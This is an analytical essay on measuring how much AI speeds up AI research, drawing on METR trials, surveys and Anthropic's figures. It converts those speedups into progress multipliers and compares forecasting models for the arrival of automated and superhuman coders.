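By Anthropic's own count, AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026 (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*). Redwood Research guessed that even a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of very little value. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* also reports that human review of code has become the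 bottleneck at Anthropic.

Time saved is a better starting point, but the answer depends on which tasks the forecaster counts. Suppose a researcher used to spend 40 hours a week on core work that AI does not speed up. With AI, she can build a data dashboard in one hour instead of 20, so she now builds four a week and spends the other 36 hours on core work. She is no faster at the tasks she did before AI. But her current output would have taken 36 + 80 = 116 hours without AI, so she looks 2.9 times as fast if the forecaster counts everything she does now. If each dashboard is worth only an hour and a half of core work, she produces 42 hours' worth of value a week instead of 40, a gain of 5%.

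Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, derive this ordering for anyone who divides limited time to get the most value. The gain in value is at least the speedup on the old mix of tasks and at most the speedup on the new mix. They call jobs like the dashboards "Cadillac tasks". People who say how much faster AI makes them are usually thinking of their present work, so their answers tend to overstate the gain in value.

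The overall gain also depends on how much of all work AI speeds up. METR (2026) examines an estimate in which Claude cuts the time for a task by 80%, making people five times as fast at it. If such tasks have a weight of 0.11 in all work, output rises by roughly 0.11 × ln 5, which METR gives as around 17%. METR thinks this figure is probably too high, because the fivefold speedup comes from the particular jobs people gave to Claude.

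A sound estimate of how much AI speeds up coding must be reduced twice more to give a multiplier for algorithmic progress, because coding is only part of a researcher's work, and researchers' labour is only one input to progress, alongside experiment compute. Other effects could raise the multiplier, since AI may also help with reading, planning and analysis, or make possible a valuable project that nobody would have attempted by hand.

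### Randomised trials

The most careful measurement of the time AI saves is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from open-source projects they worked on, and the researchers then randomly decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. Because the developers had chosen the tasks beforehand, they couldn't appear more productive by picking easier ones or writing longer code.

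The developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. Before starting, they had expected it to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still thought it had saved 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of 39% and 38%.

AI had little room to help in this setting. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and reviewers held contributions to high standards. Only 44% of the developers had previously used Cursor, the AI code editor that most of them used in the trial, and the models were mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The slowdown is therefore weak evidence about AI in late 2026. The developers' estimates of how AI affected their speed were off by about 40 percentage points, which still matters because much of the later evidence consists of people's own estimates.

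METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones, who together completed more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. At face value, AI made the returning developers 1.22 times as fast and the new developers 1.04 times as fast.

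METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. Another finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

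In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) looked for a larger effect within the same data. The average speedup was 6%. It was 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer who seemed to gain most. So more tasks of the kind participants submitted would not have changed the trial's result much. To change it substantially, the tasks they left out would have to be much better suited to AI, as the twenty-hour issues evidently were.

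### Surveys and work records

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the medians were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the wording. On one version of the value question, respondents put their gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027.

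Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who get a lot out of AI may have been more willing to answer. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see public results of the work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

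Records of people using AI avoid some of these problems. In a separate study, METR (2026) collected 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. An AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work in each transcript, and METR divided this by the time the staff member spent. The ratios ranged from about 1.5 to 13. The person with the highest ratio ran more than two agents at once on average, while the others usually ran little more than one.

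METR treats these ratios as a soft upper limit on the real gain. The model's time estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of people's own, and more often too long than too short. One staff member's sample included many changes they would not have made without AI, and these accounted for about 47% of the estimated time. The transcripts also leave out the time people spend working without AI. Epoch AI, which estimated engineers' effort on OpenAI's Codex from the code changes, warns that its method overstates productivity in a similar way.

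None of these studies measured algorithmic progress inside a leading AI company. *AI 2027* surveyed frontier researchers about this directly, mostly in November 2024. Four estimated that AI multiplied the speed of algorithmic progress across their whole company by about 1.1 to 1.2, and a fifth later said 2. The scenario used less than that, 1.05 for December 2024 and 1.13 for April 2025. Lifland thought researchers tended to forget how much of their progress depended on compute, and at least two seemed to have confused the speed of their own work with the speed of progress. The scenario also used somewhat newer AI as its baseline than the survey did. Because so few researchers answered, the survey mainly shows that people inside the companies saw a small effect at that time.

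### What Anthropic's figures imply

Anthropic publishes more about AI's role in its research than most companies. Its report *When AI builds itself* says that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in the company's earlier years. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that the share of research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If people had once spent 26% of their time on that work and now spent none, their labour would be 1.35 times as productive. The true gain could be smaller if some of this work is new and not very valuable, or larger because AI also helps with the other 74%.

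METR's Thomas Kwa made a more ambitious calculation from the code figure. Kwa (2026) assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and uses the Cobb-Douglas formula to combine code with their other work. Under these assumptions, eight times as much code makes a researcher 8^0.5, or 2.83, times as productive, even if AI doesn't help with anything else.

This result hardly changes if code and other work substitute for each other more or less easily than Cobb-Douglas assumes. If they substitute poorly, researchers soon have all the code they can use and move their time to other work. If they spend 17% of their time coding, they must code about 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much code, and their total output is 2.75 times as high. If the two substitute easily, researchers might spend 83% of their time coding. They then need to code only 4.8 times as fast to produce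 the same amount of code, and total output is 2.91 times as high. An estimate based on how much code people produce therefore depends less on the substitution assumption than one based on how fast they code.

But all this assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before. In METR's 2025 trial, developers who could use AI wrote 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines per task, with a rough central estimate of 1.83. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold output by 1.83 gives about 4.4 times as much useful code. If AI also helps less with high-stakes code than with routine code, Kwa's range for the gain in a researcher's output falls to between 1.84 and 2.08. He doubts that long-winded code explains most of the increase, because AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code in late 2025, and output per person still rose from 2.5 times the old level then to 8 times the old level in the second quarter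 of 2026.

Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, though he notes that others at METR disagree. Low-value code is harder to dismiss as an explanation than long-winded code. Kwa lists examples from METR of code that people would never have written by hand, such as a web page that draws the links between a project's tasks. More code of this kind could account for much of the rise since late 2025.

Outsiders can check little of this. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* says that evidence on automated AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by the companies. Outside reviewers occasionally see more. For its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR read five passages missing from the public version of the risk report and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

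### Anthropic's twofold test

Anthropic also tracks whether AI has caused a sustained doubling of the overall pace of its progress. In the April 2026 safety report for its model Mythos Preview, it said the speedup was well short of this and came mostly from engineering, not research judgement. Yet its staff had reported a median fourfold productivity gain.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* tries to reconcile the two statements. It takes "four times" to mean that AI is as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast. With a labour exponent of 0.55, algorithmic research would go about 2.15 times as fast. Redwood Research attributes two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one third to larger training runs, so overall progress would go about 1.75 times as fast, close to double. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the piece, doubted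 that the gain in labour was that large. He guessed, with low confidence, that it was 1.55 times, or 1.75 times for research engineering alone.

Redwood Research's figures imply that overall progress doubles when labour goes 5.3 times as fast. Redwood estimates that AI Futures Project's model requires a labour speedup of around eight times. Anthropic estimated that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or about 40 times if the observed uplift was four. Redwood finds this hard to believe, but it would follow from a labour exponent of about 0.25. With that exponent, a fourfold gain in labour speeds up algorithmic research by only 1.4 times. The disagreement could therefore be mostly about how much compute limits research.

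A company could also report honestly that it had not passed the test while AI was making its algorithmic research more than twice as fast. If algorithms account for between half and two thirds of progress, they must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall rate. Kwa's lower requirement, a labour gain of about 3.5 times, is for doubling the speed of algorithmic research alone.

### Converting coding uplift into a multiplier

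Suppose AI makes researchers three times as productive at coding, the median speed gain in METR's survey. Assume researchers used to spend half their time coding, AI gives no help with the other half, and the two kinds of work combine by the Cobb-Douglas formula. A researcher's total output rises to 3^0.5, or 1.73, times its previous level. With experiment compute unchanged and a labour exponent of 0.55, the progress multiplier is 1.73^0.55, or 1.35. If half of AI progress comes from algorithms and training compute keeps growing as before, overall progress is 1.18 times as fast.

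The table compares this with a pessimistic case and an optimistic one. In the pessimistic case, coding uplift is 2 and extra code cannot make up for a shortage of other work, so Amdahl's law applies. The optimistic case takes Anthropic's eightfold code output at face value and adds a 1.3-fold speedup on everything else.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding uplift | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Gain in a researcher's total output | 1.33 | 1.73 | 3.2 |
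| Labour exponent | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.7 |
| Progress multiplier | 1.07 | 1.35 | 2.3 |
| Speed of overall AI progress | 1.04 | 1.18 | 1.6 |

The multiplier depends heavily on the labour exponent. If a researcher's output rises by a factor of 3.2, an exponent of 0.25 gives a multiplier of 1.3 instead of 2.3. Better productivity studies would not settle the exponent's value, because they measure output, not how far extra labour can substitute for chips.

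### Whether the speedup sustains itself

AI's help can keep accelerating research on its own only if that help grows fast enough to offset new ideas becoming harder to find. Chan and colleagues, citing a study by Cunningham and others, conclude that productivity gains have not yet reached that point but that newer systems are probably getting close.

The Jones equation gives a rough estimate of whether AI added enough research to keep algorithmic progress at the same pace. In METR's survey, AI's multiplier on the value of people's work rose from 1.3 to 2 in a year, a factor of 1.54. With a labour exponent of 0.55, that produces 1.27 times as much research from the same staff and chips. If algorithmic efficiency tripled over the year and β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, is 0.5, a company needs 3^0.5, or 1.73, times as much research to keep the same pace. Even with β at 0.3, the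 lowest value in METR's simpler timelines model, it needs 1.39 times as much. In either case, AI would have supplied only part of the increase, and companies would have needed more people or chips for the rest.

Anthropic's code output leads to a different conclusion. It rose from 2.5 to 8 times the old level between late 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. By Kwa's method, that means researchers' output grew 1.79-fold and the amount of research grew 1.38-fold in about half a year. With β at 0.5, the company would have needed only 1.32 times as much research to keep its pace over that time. The margin is tiny and disappears if some of the extra code is worthless. Larger training runs also helped improve the AI, so better algorithms alone would not have produced the whole gain.

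### A range for late 2026

The multiplier was probably small in early 2026. METR's simpler model uses what METR calls educated guesses: that AI made research labour 1.33 to 2 times as productive in January 2026, and that labour has a weight of 0.12 to 0.35 relative to compute. These imply a multiplier between about 1.03 and 1.27. Greenblatt's April guess of 1.55 for labour gives 1.27 with his own exponent. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, likewise judged that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly.

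Later estimates are higher. Kwa's central figure of 2.5 for labour in mid-2026 gives a multiplier of about 1.65. METR's late-2026 estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past would require a multiplier of 3 if AI were the only cause and algorithms made up half of progress. But that estimate has a wide margin of error, and Anthropic has also been adding staff and chips, which may explain part of the increase. Naam's finding that AI improved slowly on OpenAI's real research tasks is another reason for caution.

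A defensible range for the progress multiplier at the leading companies in late 2026 is 1.2 to 3, with a central value of about 1.7. If algorithms account for half of progress and training compute follows its earlier trend, overall AI progress is between 1.1 and 2 times as fast as it would be without AI's help, most likely around 1.35 times.

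## Putting early speedups into the forecast

AI already speeds up the research that will lead to the first superhuman coder (SC). This speedup should grow as AI improves, so forecasters simulate the period before SC in small steps and raise the progress multiplier as they go.

### The loop in the *AI 2027* simulation

Lifland and Jurkovic measure the work remaining before a superhuman coder in months of progress at the 2024 pace. At each step of their simulation, the fraction *x* of that work already done determines the algorithmic progress multiplier *m*. The simulation then averages *m* with the growth rate of compute relative to its 2024 rate, because they attribute half of AI progress to algorithms and half to compute. This average is the current speed of AI progress, which determines how much work gets done before the next step. The simulation ends when no work is left.

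They intended the multiplier to follow

m = 1 + (m₀ − 1) × [(m₁ − 1) / (m₀ − 1)]^x

where m₀ is today's multiplier and m₁ is the SC's. Subtracting 1 leaves only the extra speed that comes from AI, and this extra speed grows by the same factor with each equal portion of the work.

Suppose 60 months of work remain and compute keeps growing at the 2024 rate. The multiplier is 1.1 today and will be 8.5, Lifland's median, when an SC arrives. The extra speed from AI must therefore grow 75-fold, from 0.1 to 7.5. Halfway through the work it has grown by the square root of 75, or 8.7 times, so the multiplier is 1.87 and overall progress is 1.43 times as fast as in 2024. All the work takes 39 months. The table also shows the results from a faulty formula in the original code.

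| Work done | Multiplier, intended | Time passed | Multiplier, faulty | Time passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 1.10 | 0 months | 1.10 | 0 months |
| 15 months | 1.29 | 13.8 months | 1.83 | 12.4 months |
| 30 months | 1.87 | 25.7 months | 3.06 | 21.3 months |
| 45 months | 3.55 | 34.3 months | 5.10 | 27.4 months |
| 60 months | 8.50 | 39.0 months | 8.50 | 31.4 months |

Under the intended formula, the first half of the work takes almost 26 months and the second half takes 13. AI speeds up the work most near the end, when little is left, so the SC's multiplier affects the date less than one might expect. The work takes 49 months with a multiplier of 2.5 and 30 months with a multiplier of 40, the two ends of Lifland's 80% range. If the multiplier were 8.5 from the first day, the work would take less than 13 months.

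In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed that the code had interpolated the whole multiplier, when it should have subtracted 1 first and added it back afterwards. In their example, which has the same starting and final multipliers as the table, the code gave 3.06 at the midpoint instead of 1.87. They estimate that the bug made their median date for an SC about nine months too early.

The faulty formula also roughly reproduces the simulation's results for the time-horizon method. Lifland's figures gave 76 months from March 2025 without help from AI if the doubling time stayed constant, and about 40 if each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The faulty formula shortens these to 40 and 21 months, or July 2028 and December 2026. According to AI Futures Project, the simulation with median settings gave September 2028 and January 2027. The intended formula would have given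 about April 2029 and May 2027.

Lifland and Jurkovic also assumed that if no SC had arrived, the contribution of human researchers would start to grow half as fast in about 2028, and compute would do the same in 2029. They weren't sure whether AI would multiply the slower human effort or add to it. With a multiplier of 3, multiplying gives 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and adding gives 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, so they took the geometric mean, 1.94.

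These slowdowns make early help from AI more valuable. Suppose the 60 months of work began in January 2025 and both inputs slowed at the start of 2029. Without AI, the last 12 months of work would take 24 months, and the SC would arrive in January 2031. With AI and the intended formula, it would arrive in April 2028, before the slowdown. AI would save 33 months, compared with 21 without the slowdown.

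### The forecast without speedups

In an online discussion of the forecast, one participant guessed that the speedups made the SC arrive about 1.5 times sooner, and then ran Lifland's simulation without them. The median arrival date moved from about the start of 2029 to March 2031.

A critic who had read the code replied that ordinary readers did not realise how much the result depended on AI speeding up research. The critic also found this assumption hard to argue with, because several parameters included some acceleration and all seemed to rest on the same intuition.

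The speedups mattered a lot, removing 26 months from a wait of about six years. But without them, the forecast's median would still have been in 2031, so the estimates of remaining work had more influence on the date. The participant probably ran the code before the bug was fixed, in which case the bug accounted for about a third of the 26 months.

### The corrections of May 2025

Lifland revised both of his methods a month after publishing them. The median for time-horizon extension moved from August 2027 to February 2029, and the median for benchmarks-and-gaps moved from December 2028 to March 2030. He ran 5,000 simulations to estimate the effect of each change, so those estimates are imprecise and don't add up exactly to the total shifts.

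| Change | Time-horizon extension | Benchmarks-and-gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns to research | 13 months later | 8 months later |
| Shrinking doubling times more likely at long horizons | 5 months later | 1 month earlier |
| Uncertainty about the algorithmic share | 3 months later | 2 months later |
| Algorithmic share raised from 50% to 55% | 1 month earlier | 3 months earlier |
| New forecast of research staff | no change | 4 months later |
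| New forecast of compute | no change | 2 months later |
| Uncertainty about how fast doubling times shrink | 1 month later | 1 month later |
| Total | 18 months later | 15 months later |

The biggest change was adding diminishing returns. In the original loop, the forecasters had assumed without noticing that if AI permanently doubled research effort, algorithms would permanently improve twice as fast.

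In the 60-month example, suppose algorithmic efficiency would grow 5x a year without AI, and β in the Jones equation is 0.5, so companies must keep increasing their research effort to maintain that pace. If the multiplier applies to research effort, the work takes about 50 months instead of 39. By the end, AI makes research effort 8.5 times as large, but algorithms improve only about twice as fast as they would without AI.

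### The AI Futures Model up to full coding automation

For the *AI 2027* simulation, the forecasters had to guess the SC's multiplier and enter it as an input. The AI Futures Model of December 2025 instead calculates the speedup at each moment from how much coding AI can do and how much compute the company has for experiments. Thomas Kwa summarised the equations in a comment on the LessWrong forum's version of the announcement, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025).

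The calculation starts from the time horizon that AI would need to automate all of a company's coding. The developers simulate progress with only human researchers to work out how much effective compute corresponded to each past time horizon. They then extend that relationship to the required horizon to find the effective compute at which an automated coder (AC) would exist, which is the model's only use of the time horizon.

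They then estimate the share of coding tasks that AI can do at each level of effective compute below the one required for an AC. The curve has to match today's coding uplift and reach 100% at the AC level. As the share rises, the company gains coding labour, though doing more of the automated tasks makes up only slightly for a shortage of labour on the others. Adding coders in parallel also brings diminishing returns. Twenty times as many coders achieve about as much as the original coders working √20, or about 4.5, times as fast.

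Coding labour L and experiment compute C together determine how many experiments the company can carry out:

X = [a × C^(0.65ρ) + (1 − a) × L^(0.5ρ)]^(1/ρ)

Here *a* is the weight on compute, and ρ determines how easily labour and compute can replace each other. As ρ approaches 0 the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas, and at −1 it becomes a harmonic mean. The developers' median for ρ is about −0.155, much closer to Cobb-Douglas. With equal weights and fixed compute, 20 times as much coding labour doubles the number of experiments. Unlimited coding labour would multiply the number of experiments by nearly 90, but the developers are very unsure about this limit. Kwa reports that they give a 90% range of 2 to 201 for how many times faster unlimited coding could make research.

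Total research effort is the number of experiments multiplied by research taste, and it raises algorithmic efficiency according to the Jones equation. Multiplying efficiency by training compute gives a new level of effective compute, and the loop repeats. In a reply to comments, one of the developers estimated that AI sped up software research by a factor of only 1.1 at the end of 2025, so most of the speedup in this model comes later.

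### Why the new model gave a later date

With Lifland's median settings, the new model gives December 2031 for an SC. The old time-horizon simulation gave January 2027 when it used shrinking doubling times, as the new model does at those settings. AI Futures Project attributes the difference of about five years to four causes:

- Less help from AI before the SC: about two years
- New parameter estimates: about one year
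- Slower expected growth in compute and research staff: about one year
- Experiment compute as an input to research: about one year

The two years attributed to weaker help reflect both diminishing returns and lower estimates of how useful AI is on the way to an SC. The bug accounts for half of the change in those estimates, and the other half comes from the forecasters' formula, which was too optimistic even when coded correctly.

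The delay is shorter, about three and a quarter years, if measured from September 2028, the old simulation's date for a constant doubling time.

Most of the five-year change came from improving the model rather than from new measurements of AI. AI Futures Project attributes 0.6 years to 80% time horizons having grown more slowly than the old median settings predicted, although its 2026 grading of the *AI 2027* predictions found growth slightly ahead of a central path. If rethinking the model can move a date by several years, the date is probably uncertain by at least that much.

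AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objects to substantial errors in news coverage of the new model. Lifland's personal median for a superhuman coder had already been 2030, later than either of his April 2025 models gave, so his own forecast changed less than the model's.

### How much depends on shorter doublings

The date in the AI Futures Model depends heavily on whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. Kwa found that changing this setting could move the AC from 2028 to 2049. When a developer made each doubling only 1% easier than the last, the AC arrived in January 2040. Raising the current doubling time to 9.5 months instead had nearly the same effect. Kokotajlo reports that assuming a constant doubling time delays his own date by five years, to 2034, but that the date is 2030 if that constant time is four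 months, as it has been in recent years.

The forecast depends heavily on how much each doubling time shrinks because the required horizon is so long. Lifland's median requirement is about 125 years of work, which is 19 doublings from Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes. If the next doubling takes 5.5 months and the doubling time stays constant, reaching that horizon takes 105 months. It takes 96 months if each doubling takes 1% less time than the last, and 48 months if each takes 10% less. The slower paths also continue well into the 2030s, when the model assumes slower growth in compute and staff, which pushes the latest dates back further.

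A commenter on the LessWrong post objected that useful abilities will not arrive any sooner if the time horizon rises sharply only because of how task length measures ability. The developers replied that a very long time horizon would be direct evidence that AI could automate coding.

The reply works only if the required horizon stays the same for every curve, and Kokotajlo doubts that it should. He says that switching to a constant doubling time changes how he interprets a long horizon, so he might need to change the requirement too. Someone who thinks two-year projects are much harder than one-year projects has less reason to require a horizon of 125 years, which Kwa and Kokotajlo both consider far more than necessary. The gap between 2028 and 2049 therefore overstates the disagreement, because it comes from changing the curve but not the requirement.

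### A model with eight parameters

METR's Thomas Kwa responded to this sensitivity by building a model without time horizons. It has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and he spent about 15 hours on it. Its main equation is

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

where S is algorithmic efficiency, S′ the rate at which it rises, L human research labour, C compute and *f* the share of AI research and development (R&D) that AI can do. Effective compute, C × S, then determines the next value of *f*.

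Kwa's simulations start in January 2026, with AI doing 25% to 50% of the tasks and algorithmic efficiency growing 5x a year. Until 2029, compute grows 2.6x a year and research staff double every year. After that, compute grows more slowly and staff grow by only 10% a year. In the median simulation, AI can do 99% of the work in 2032. By 2035, research output is typically between 300 and 3,000 times what it was.

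A simple calculation without any feedback gives nearly the same date. In the middle of Kwa's ranges, AI starts at 37.5%, and getting to 99% takes about two million times more effective compute. If efficiency keeps growing 5x a year and compute 2.6x, effective compute grows 13x a year and reaches that level in 5.7 years, in September 2031. So in the middle of his ranges, AI help does little more than offset slower growth in staff and compute and the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

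The date depends mainly on how quickly gains in effective compute turn into automation. In the same calculation, the fast end of Kwa's range for this rate gives 99% automation at the end of 2028, and the slow end gives spring 2034. How quickly ideas get harder to find also matters, since a β of 0.9 moves his median to 2034.

The weight on labour has little effect on the date, because if labour counts for less, compute counts for more, and Kwa expects both to grow quickly. The weight does greatly affect estimates of today's multiplier.

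Kwa later argued that the recent rise in coding uplift already makes the latest dates unlikely. Suppose AI could do at most 20% of the work at the start of 2025 and 37.5% (an uplift of 1.6) a year later. If the odds that AI can do a given task keep growing at that rate, the share of work it can do will reach 95% around the end of 2029 and 99% in late 2031.

But the starting figures are guesses. A developer of the AI Futures Model corrected the 1.6, which Kwa had taken from the model's website, to 1.8. With that figure, AI would reach 99% in early 2030, so an error of 0.2 in a number that nobody has measured well changes the date by nearly two years. The developer also thought Kwa's model gave an implausibly high probability that AI would do 99% of the work before 2040, and Kwa agreed that he was less certain overall than the model's results implied.

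### If compute growth slows

The compute-slowdown model that Whitfill and colleagues published in November 2025 has no feedback from AI labour at all. Since compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, they forecast with a fixed ratio:

future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth)

If compute growth halves, the doubling time doubles. In the *AI 2027* simulation, a progress multiplier of 1.5 would offset this slowdown, because (1.5 + 0.5) / 2 = 1. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, no amount of AI labour would make any difference.

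A slowdown delays longer milestones more because more of the progress towards them happens after it begins. For example, the earlier extrapolation from an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes in April 2026 reached ten work-years in July 2030. If the doubling time goes from four months to eight at the start of 2028, that date moves to about January 2033. A horizon of 40 hours would still arrive in 2027.

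Whitfill and colleagues put a one-month horizon at 50% success as late as 2033 partly because they used the older trend, in which the horizon doubled every seven months. METR has since estimated a 50% horizon of 17.4 hours for an April 2026 model, only 3.3 doublings short of a work-month. Even if the doubling time had immediately risen from 129 to 258 days, AI would reach a work-month in about August 2028. The 2033 date is therefore outdated, but the newer measurements don't show whether progress would slow in proportion to compute.

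The evidence from other technologies is mixed. One commenter on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* argued for extending the trend by calendar time, because progress in computer chips fits calendar time better than cumulative investment. Another cited Nagy and colleagues (2013), who compared 62 technologies and found that falling costs followed cumulative production slightly better than calendar time. The two fit almost equally well because production usually grew exponentially. Data from a period of steady growth in AI compute likewise can't show what would happen if that growth stopped.

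### What produces the different dates

| Model | Help from AI | Role of experiment compute | Measure of ability | Central result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* time-horizon simulation | Multiplier rises to a guessed value | None | Time horizon | SC in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model | Follows from the share of coding tasks AI can do | Partly replaceable by coding labour | Time horizon, converted to effective compute | SC at the end of 2031 |
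| Kwa's model | Follows from the share of all R&D tasks AI can do | Replaceable by labour (Cobb-Douglas) | Share of tasks | 99% of R&D in 2032 |
| Compute-slowdown model | None | The only input to research | Time horizon | One-month horizon at 50% in 2033 |

The AI Futures Model and Kwa's model give similar dates for different reasons. The AI Futures Model assumes that superhuman coding requires a very demanding time horizon and that doublings get easier. Kwa makes neither assumption, but his milestone covers 99% of all AI R&D, not just coding. Their agreement is therefore weaker support for a date in the early 2030s than it seems, especially because Kwa based his model on the AI Futures Model and took several estimates from it.

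For the period before an SC, the most important disagreement is whether research can speed up without faster compute growth. The benchmarks-and-gaps estimate, updated with 2026 evidence, put an SC 44 to 47 months away as of March 2026 without AI speedups. If the multiplier was 1.2 then and rises to 8.5, the intended *AI 2027* formula shortens this to 26 to 28 months, or mid-2028. With the diminishing returns from the earlier example, it takes about three years, until early 2029. If only compute matters, the date stays at late 2029 or early 2030, or later if compute growth slows. Early speedups bring the SC forward by about 10 to 18 months, provided that AI labour can speed up research at all.

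## Stating the forecast, comparing it and revising it

A simulation of AI progress produces thousands of dates, one per run. In each run, the forecaster draws a value for every uncertain input, such as the doubling time, and records when the milestone arrives. If 30% of the runs reach the milestone before 2029, the model's probability of it arriving before 2029 is 30%.

The same set of runs can give different headline dates. The median is the date by which half of them have reached the milestone, and the mode is the single most likely year. The median is usually later, because some runs reach the milestone very late. A single run with every input set to its median may give a third date. AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers compared the year in the title of *AI 2027*, which was roughly a mode, with the group's later medians. Lifland explains in AXRP's *50* (2026), an interview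 about the scenario, that 2027 was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. His median had moved later by the time they published, but changing the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting.

A forecast also needs stated conditions. Lifland and Jurkovic's April 2025 forecast assumes no large-scale catastrophe, no major supply-chain disruption, and no slowdown imposed by governments or the companies themselves.

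### Adjusting the model's result

Forecasters usually adjust a model's output before publishing a date as their own, because no model includes everything. In December 2025, Lifland's simulation gave a median of late 2030 for an automated coder (AC). According to AI Futures Project, he moved the median to mid-2032. He also moved the date by which an AC was 90% likely from 2062 to 2085, and gave a 10% chance of an AC by mid-2027.

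His main reason for forecasting a later date was that the model probably had undiscovered faults. In April 2025 he had forecast a superhuman coder (SC) in 2030 when his model gave December 2028, and he later thought 2030 looked more accurate. He wanted a smaller correction this time because he had tested the new model better. Both corrections added about a year and a half, but the first lengthened the wait for SC by about 40% and the second by about a third.

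Lifland was also concerned that the model assumes training data improves in step with algorithms. He guessed that modelling data separately would make the date a little later, at least if AI-generated data can't fully replace other kinds.

Undiscovered mistakes could also make a forecast too late, so it isn't obvious that they justify a later date. Lifland's support for choosing a later date comes mostly from a single episode, in which he compared his old guess with a newer one. Nobody yet knows when an SC will actually arrive, so neither guess can be checked. But the biggest faults he had found in the 2025 simulation, the interpolation bug and the missing diminishing returns, had both made its dates too early. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* gives a more general argument, that working inside a model makes it hard to consider every factor. All the April 2025 forecasters moved their dates later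 for such reasons, Jurkovic from 2027 to 2028 and FutureSearch from 2032 to 2033.

Kokotajlo kept the December model's median but widened the distribution on both sides. He felt intuitively that an AC was less than five years away, and he had private information that pointed to an earlier date, but caution pointed to a later one. He gave a 9% chance of dramatic acceleration by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can do almost everything, would still not exist in 2050.

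Brendan Halstead, their co-author, thought the model's August 2026 results were too confident. They gave a 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and AI Futures Project reports that he cut these to 60% and 80%. One way to get the same figures is to trust the model with 80% probability and give the other 20% to a slower view, in which the chances are only 20% and 40%:

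0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%

Writing an adjustment this way shows which beliefs it depends on. A forecaster who finds the slower view too pessimistic, or gives it less weight, should adjust the model less.

### Published dates for automated coding

The table lists forecasts after such adjustments. The 2025 figures for SC come from Lifland and Jurkovic's document. The 2031 figure comes from FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), in which one of the company's forecasters revised his view. AI Futures Project published the rest.

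| Date made | Forecaster | Milestone | Median | Range or other probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Jurkovic | SC | 2028 | 80% range: 2026 to 2040 |
| April 2025 | Lifland | SC | 2030 | 80% range: 2026 to after 2050 |
| April 2025 | FutureSearch | SC | 2033 | 80% range: 2027 to after 2050 |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | AC | Late 2029 | |
| December 2025 | Lifland | AC | Mid-2032 | 80% range: mid-2027 to 2085 |
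| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | AC | Mid-2028 | |
| April 2026 | Lifland | AC | Mid-2030 | |
| April 2026 | One FutureSearch forecaster | SC | 2031 | |
| August 2026 | Halstead | AC | Before 2030 | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |

The dates for an SC would be a few months later than those for an AC. The April 2026 update gives Lifland's previous median as early 2032, slightly earlier than the date given in the December announcement.

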